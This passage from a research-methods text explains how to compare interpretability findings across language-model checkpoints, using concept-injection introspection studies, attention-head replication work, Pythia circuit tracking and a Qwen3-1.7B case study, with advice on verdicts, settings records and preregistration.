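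### Injected concepts in Claude and Llama

Research on whether language models can notice changes to their own activations shows how hard the five questions can be to answer in practice. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a text about some concept and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". The model succeeded if it reported an injection and named the concept before its own words could have given the concept away. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models succeeded less often.

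An independent researcher then tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, at reduced precision (8-bit FP8) and with two concepts ("love" and text in capital letters). None of the 400 injections met all the criteria, and none of the 80 control trials produced a false report. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's post-training at large scale rather than from post-training in general.

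Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got positive results on the same Llama model, using 821 concepts and eight layers. With the injection at layer 30, the model reported an injected thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers. It never did so in 50 control trials. At layer 70, the rate was 4.3%, the lowest of the eight layers.

The failed replication seems to have injected at the wrong depth for Llama. It used layer 84 of 126, with further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100, but Llama's best layer was only about a quarter of the way through the model. The researcher had matched the relative depth at which the Claude models were most sensitive, about two thirds of the way through.

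The other questions also reveal problems:

- **Positive control.** At high strengths, Llama named the injected concept but wrote nonsense, so the injection worked. But the researcher had no setting at which Llama was known to report injections. Layer 30 could now serve as one.
- **Sensitivity.** The 400 trials were spread over two concepts, five strengths and two prompts, which left 20 trials per combination. A success rate of 20% in any one combination would have produced no hits only about 1% of the time. A rate of 5% would have produced none 36% of the time.
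- **Concepts.** More trials on the same two concepts would not have shown how Llama handles others. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B and found that the model detected 258 of them less than 32% of the time. Two concepts drawn at random would both come from this group 27% of the time. "Love" and capital letters weren't random choices, since they had worked in Claude, but what is easy for Claude may be hard for Llama.

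Nobody has tested the difference between Claude and Llama, and it can't be tested from the published numbers. Lindsey's 20% includes only trials where the model named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald report 12.9% at layer 30, but their grader accepted any related concept, and they left incoherent answers out of the total. They kept a strength if at least 5% of the answers were coherent at every layer, so a rate of 30% might describe only a small share of the trials. The strengths are also raw coefficients, which aren't comparable between models. The failed replication is most likely due to the choice of layer, but confirming this would require rerunning it at layer 30 with the same concepts, precision and scoring.

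### What counts as detecting an injection

The positive results need their own controls, because adding a vector may just make a model say "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald asked Llama and Qwen3-235B whether *another* model had received an injection, which they had no way of knowing. Under steering, both models said yes at many layers about as often as when asked about themselves. At a layer where the answers to the two questions did differ, Qwen still claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

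The researchers originally treated the gap between the two questions as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. They lost confidence in this interpretation after finding that a longer version of the question about the model itself also lowered the rate at early layers. Prompt length may explain much of the gap.

Naming an injected concept also seems to be a separate ability from noticing the injection. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. When the researchers stopped steering before the model answered, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when they had injected the concept at later layers. Two models could therefore differ on Lindsey's combined measure because one is more easily steered into talking about a concept.

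The wording of the prompt matters too, and in different ways for different models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, removed it, and then measured the probability that the model would say "yes" when asked about it. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After they added a document about how introspection in language models might work, these became 0.8% and 39.9%. The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the accuracy of each model, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%:

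| | No document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Someone who used only the plain prompt would conclude that Llama has the ability and Qwen doesn't, while someone who always included the document would conclude the reverse. Llama's score of 37.9% means that "yes" was more likely without an injection than with one. The Llama results come from three versions of each steering vector and the Qwen results from ten, but the reversal is too large to ignore.

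Macar and colleagues consider the ability fairly robust to wording. Three of the seven prompts they tried on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B gave moderate detection with no false positives in either model. But a prompt that demanded a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma and not in Qwen, so here too the effect of wording depended on the model. When comparing checkpoints, it is safer to run several prompts on both models and report all the results.

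Macar and colleagues also give the best evidence that models other than Claude can detect injections. They tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The base and SFT checkpoints often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. The DPO checkpoint was the first to make almost no false reports, and it reported an injection 9.8 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The SFT checkpoint reported an injection 11.5 points less often when there was one.

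They then applied DPO to the SFT checkpoint themselves and got 14.4 (± 1.6). A variant of DPO without its reference model got 12.8 (± 2.1). The gap is 1.6 and the combined margin is 2.6, so these results don't show which version works better. That is true whether the margins are standard errors or 95% intervals. The two official checkpoints clearly differ, with a gap of 21.3 and a combined margin of about 2.5.

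A model can also respond to an injection internally without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of the injection in Qwen's middle layers that faded in the last few. In Gemma 3 27B, removing a direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, although false reports also rose from 0% to 7.3%. So when two checkpoints have different detection rates, post-training may have changed how readily the model says "yes" more than how it responds internally.

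### When an intervention works on only some models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested an earlier finding on a larger model and found a much weaker effect. Ortu and colleagues (2024) had given models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can recall the true answer (Apple) or copy the false one (Google). They found that a few attention heads largely determine which it does.

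In their reproduction, Dotsinski and colleagues first checked whether the models could do the task. The original study used only prompts that the model supposedly completed correctly without the false statement. But the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. For Pythia 6.9B, the number was 9,137. They filtered the prompts again for each model, and the main findings still held for both.

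In GPT-2 small, the share of true answers rose from 5.0% to 46.1% when the attention that two heads pay to the false answer was multiplied by five. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither switching off the main copying head nor boosting two heads that favour the true answer had much effect. The share rose only from 15% to 22%.

The rise is 41 points in one model and 7 in the other. With thousands of prompts per model, the sampling error of each percentage is below one point, so the difference is real, but its cause is less clear. Dotsinski and colleagues chose the Llama heads with the logit lens, which they note may work badly in larger models. About half of the final score for either answer appeared only in Llama's last layer. They had no positive control to show that the method can find specialized heads in Llama when they exist, so they leave open whether the heads are less specialized or the method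 missed them.

The prompts could also explain part of the difference. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers, and many of these contain the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". In GPT-2 small, boosting the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three of the topics. Each model had its own filtered set of prompts, so a different mix of topics could change the effect even if the mechanism were the same.

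Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as the intervention. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time without any change to its heads. A comparison between checkpoints should therefore use prompts that both models complete correctly, and report results for each topic and format.

### The same algorithm in different heads

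Whether a finding carries over to another checkpoint also depends on how we describe it. Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four simple tasks such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Individual heads gained and lost functions during training, while the models' performance stayed about the same. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A head in layer 5 that had helped the model count upwards lost this function late in training, and a head in layer 11 took it over at the same point.

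Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed too. For indirect object identification, one group of heads detects which name is repeated, a second group passes this information on, and a third copies the other name. At checkpoints throughout training, they measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The result was similar in the larger models.

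So "the name-copying head disappeared" and "the name-copying algorithm persisted" can both be true of the same pair of checkpoints. Shares of 50% to 70% also leave room for other routes to the answer, so they don't show that nothing else changed. The evidence comes from one family of models, on tasks that even small models can learn, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

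### A changed measurement or a changed computation

Chen and colleagues tested whether the difference they had found in Qwen3-1.7B reflects a change in how the model computes. They found 138 edges that appear in the base graph and in every GRPO graph but not in the SFT graph. Of these, 86 lead to a single layer-22 feature, which responds to numbers, spaces and markup. The most obvious explanation is that fine-tuning weakened the influence of earlier features on this one.

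To check this, they removed the earlier features from the activations on 200 prompts and measured the later feature. It became 4.9% stronger in the base model and 5.7% stronger in the SFT model, so the earlier features slightly suppress it rather than drive it, and no less so after fine-tuning. The edge weights can't show suppression because they are products of feature strengths, which are never negative. Fine-tuning had instead changed how strongly the features fired together.

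A larger test covered all the features involved in the difference between the graphs. Chen and colleagues took the layer-14 features that have edges found only in the SFT graph (D_SFT) and those that have edges found only in the base graph (D_base), leaving out features that are in both sets. For 4,816 new passages, they replaced these features' contributions with those from a different passage and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They write this shift as Δ(M, D) for model M and feature set D. The decisive statistic was

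J = [Δ(SFT, D_SFT) − Δ(SFT, D_base)] − [Δ(base, D_SFT) − Δ(base, D_base)]

J is a difference between differences, so features that matter equally in both models cancel out. It is positive if the features specific to the SFT graph matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the features specific to the base graph.

Before calculating J, they required each set to move its own model's predictions more than a random set of features with the same size and similar firing rates. They ran the test at three graph sizes:

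| Edges per graph | D_SFT in the SFT model, relative to random features | D_base in the base model, relative to random features | J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37× | 0.3× | not interpreted |
| 5,000 | 22× | 2.0× | −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) |
| 10,000 | 12× | 7.9× | −0.016 (−0.022 to −0.011) |

The features specific to the SFT graph clearly influence the model's predictions. (The ratios compare averages, and a few passages probably contribute a lot to them. At 10,000 edges, the ratio of medians was 3.5.) But these features already influenced the base model's predictions. At 5,000 edges, replacing them shifted the predictions by 0.549 in the SFT model and by 0.581 in the base model.

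Chen and colleagues' plan required the same outcome at all three sizes for a clear verdict. At 2,000 edges, the base set did worse than random features, so the verdict was "mixed". At the other two sizes, J was negative, the opposite of what we would expect if the SFT model had a new mechanism. They stopped using "rewiring" for what SFT does and claim only that the structure of the graph changed.

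A new feature in a dictionary, a cluster that splits or a probe that stops working shows that a measurement changed, but the model's computation may not have. To claim that the computation changed, a researcher needs to intervene on the relevant components in both checkpoints and test whether the effects differ.

### Four verdicts

Most comparisons between checkpoints should end in one of four verdicts. The wordings in this table are built from the cases above and in the Qwen3-1.7B study:

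| Verdict | When it applies | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | The second model passes the same test, and the effect goes in the same direction | "SFT moved the graph further from the base than any two reruns were from each other, in Qwen3-1.7B (5 of 5 runs) and Llama-3.1-8B (4 of 4)." |
| Different | A test of the difference itself is positive, with the instrument matched | "After 29 steps, four SFT runs had moved the graph by 0.057–0.062 and four DPO runs by 0.032–0.036. The probability of ranges this separate is at most 1/35 if the recipes are equivalent. We calculated this after seeing the data." |
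| Not detected | The second model passes a positive control, but the test finds no effect | "GRPO did not move the graph further than its reruns differ. The test would have flagged a shift in edge Jaccard of 0.0023, about a tenth of the shift from SFT." |
| Not comparable | The instruments can't be matched, or the second model fails the positive control | "The studies of Claude and Llama used different layers, concepts and scoring rules, so we can't tell whether the models differ." |

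Researchers who report that a finding replicated should describe what replicated. In the Pythia results, the algorithm replicated but the list of heads did not. An effect can also replicate at a smaller size. If model A scores 0.30 and model B scores 0.15, and B's effect is reliable on its own, the researcher can report a replication, along with both estimates and the interval for the difference.

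"Not detected" doesn't mean "absent", which would take an equivalence test to show, so the report should state the conditions tested and the smallest detectable effect. For the failed replication on Llama, a careful report would be: "At layer 84, we saw no successes in 20 trials for any combination of concept, strength and prompt. This rules out rates above about 14% for each combination, but doesn't cover other concepts or earlier layers." This wording is less striking than "Llama can't introspect", but it is consistent with the later result at layer 30.

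Researchers are probably most reluctant to give the verdict "not comparable", because it sounds like wasted work. But Chen and colleagues in effect gave it to their function-calling prompts, which had failed the positive control. Reporting that result as a second non-detection would have made GRPO's effect look smaller for no good reason.

### A one-page record of settings

A reader can only check a verdict with a record of what the researchers did to each checkpoint. The paper on Qwen3-1.7B includes a reproducibility checklist, which covers data files, scripts, seeds and known gaps. The record below adds the checks from the five questions and uses that study as an example:

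| Item | Example: SFT and GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|
| Claim and level of description | SFT changes which features are strong together. No claim about mechanism |
| Checkpoints and their parent | Base model, five SFT runs, five GRPO runs, all from the same base |
| Behaviour in each checkpoint | Accuracy on 100 held-out problems: SFT +0.11, GRPO +0.36 |
| Test inputs | 500 passages from the Pile, cut at 64 tokens, read at the last token |
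| Features and fit | Dictionary fitted to the base model, 32,768 features. Unexplained variance of 0.059 in all three kinds of checkpoint |
| Nominal settings | Layers 14 and 22, 50 features per layer, 2,000 products per passage, 10,000 edges |
| Operating points | Exactly 50 active features in every model, because the dictionary fixes the number |
| Environment and numerical floor | All graphs on H200 GPUs. Rebuilding on another GPU type changes the graph by about 0.037 |
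| Reruns | SFT: four seeds, 0.034–0.038 apart. GRPO: five runs with different step counts, 0.035–0.039 apart |
| Positive control | SFT, detected on general text but not on function-calling prompts |
| Smallest detectable effect | A shift of 0.0023 in edge Jaccard for GRPO |
| Test of the difference | SFT against DPO at 29 steps, ranges fully separate |
| Planned in advance | Replication on Llama: yes. The 1/35 for SFT against DPO: no |
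| Missing material | One GRPO checkpoint deleted. The starting LoRA weights of the first SFT run had no fixed seed |

It helps to generate as much of this as possible automatically. Chen and colleagues' software now writes the checkpoint name into every graph file, and the files for the SFT runs also contain the training seed, the optimizer settings and a hash of the training script. They had to add checkpoint names to 23 older files, and some others still lack them. Files for graphs made with random directions also have to identify the random encoder, because otherwise nothing distinguishes them from files for graphs made with the trained dictionary.

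The false scaling law in one of their earlier drafts shows what can happen without such a record. The draft compared the weight going to the top 1% of features in two models, which it gave as 51.1% for one with 1.7 billion parameters and 84.0% for one with 8 billion. Besides the problem with dictionary width, the 51.1% came from a pilot study on Pythia-70m, a different model with a different dictionary. It also counted the top 1% of *active* features, while the 84.0% counted the top 1% of the whole dictionary.

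The checklist also includes comparing a graph with itself to test the comparison software. The Jaccard similarity must be exactly 1. This catches errors in loading or matching files, but not errors that affect both copies in the same way.

### Writing the plan down in advance

Preregistration means recording the analysis and the possible conclusions before seeing the results. It is especially useful for comparing checkpoints because there are so many layers, cut-offs and prompts to choose from that some combination will usually show a difference. A plan should give the settings, the positive control, the smallest effect of interest and the result that would lead to each conclusion.

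Chen and colleagues did this for several of their experiments. For DPO, the plan had a separate outcome for each possible problem, such as too little data or reruns too similar to give a usable band. When the number of DPO runs outside the band varied with training length, the plan required them to report all the counts instead of picking a favourable one.

An experiment can follow its plan exactly and still answer the wrong question. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answer was a correct function call, and the plan required the rejected answer to be different text. All 900 rejected answers in the first version of the data met this rule, but when the team looked at them, it found that none was a function call. They were fragments of the model's reasoning, about 400 characters long on average, while the correct calls averaged 76. The plan was meant to test learning to prefer correct calls over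 incorrect ones. Training on these pairs would instead have taught the model to skip its reasoning and write a short call, and the experiment would have measured the effect of that change in format.

The team fixed this before training any models by switching off the model's reasoning mode and regenerating the answers. This time, 273 prompts gave no pair because the model was already right, and the team discarded another 229 because the answer still wasn't a function call. That left 398 pairs, above the plan's minimum of 200. They added an amendment explaining the change and deleted the first data set.

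The original rule checked that the two answers differed, but not how they differed. A better rule would have required every rejected answer to be a valid function call with the wrong content. It is hard to anticipate every such problem, so the plan should also include reading a few dozen examples of the data before training.

Code can introduce the same kind of error. The causal test had its own plan, with one outcome for features that matter more in the SFT model and another for no clear difference. The program assigned the second outcome to every result that didn't qualify for the first, so it would have labelled a clearly negative J as "no difference". The team found this error and three others when they reviewed the pilot. Another was that the pilot had paired the graph from one SFT run with the weights of another. They fixed all four and recorded the corrections before the main test.

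The timing of a plan is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues used their version-control history to show when they wrote each plan. They disclose that they committed one plan three seconds before the job it describes began. The plan therefore came before that job's results, but earlier results could still have guided it. The amendments are at least as informative as the plans, because they show which problems the researchers found, when they found them, and what they had already seen by then.
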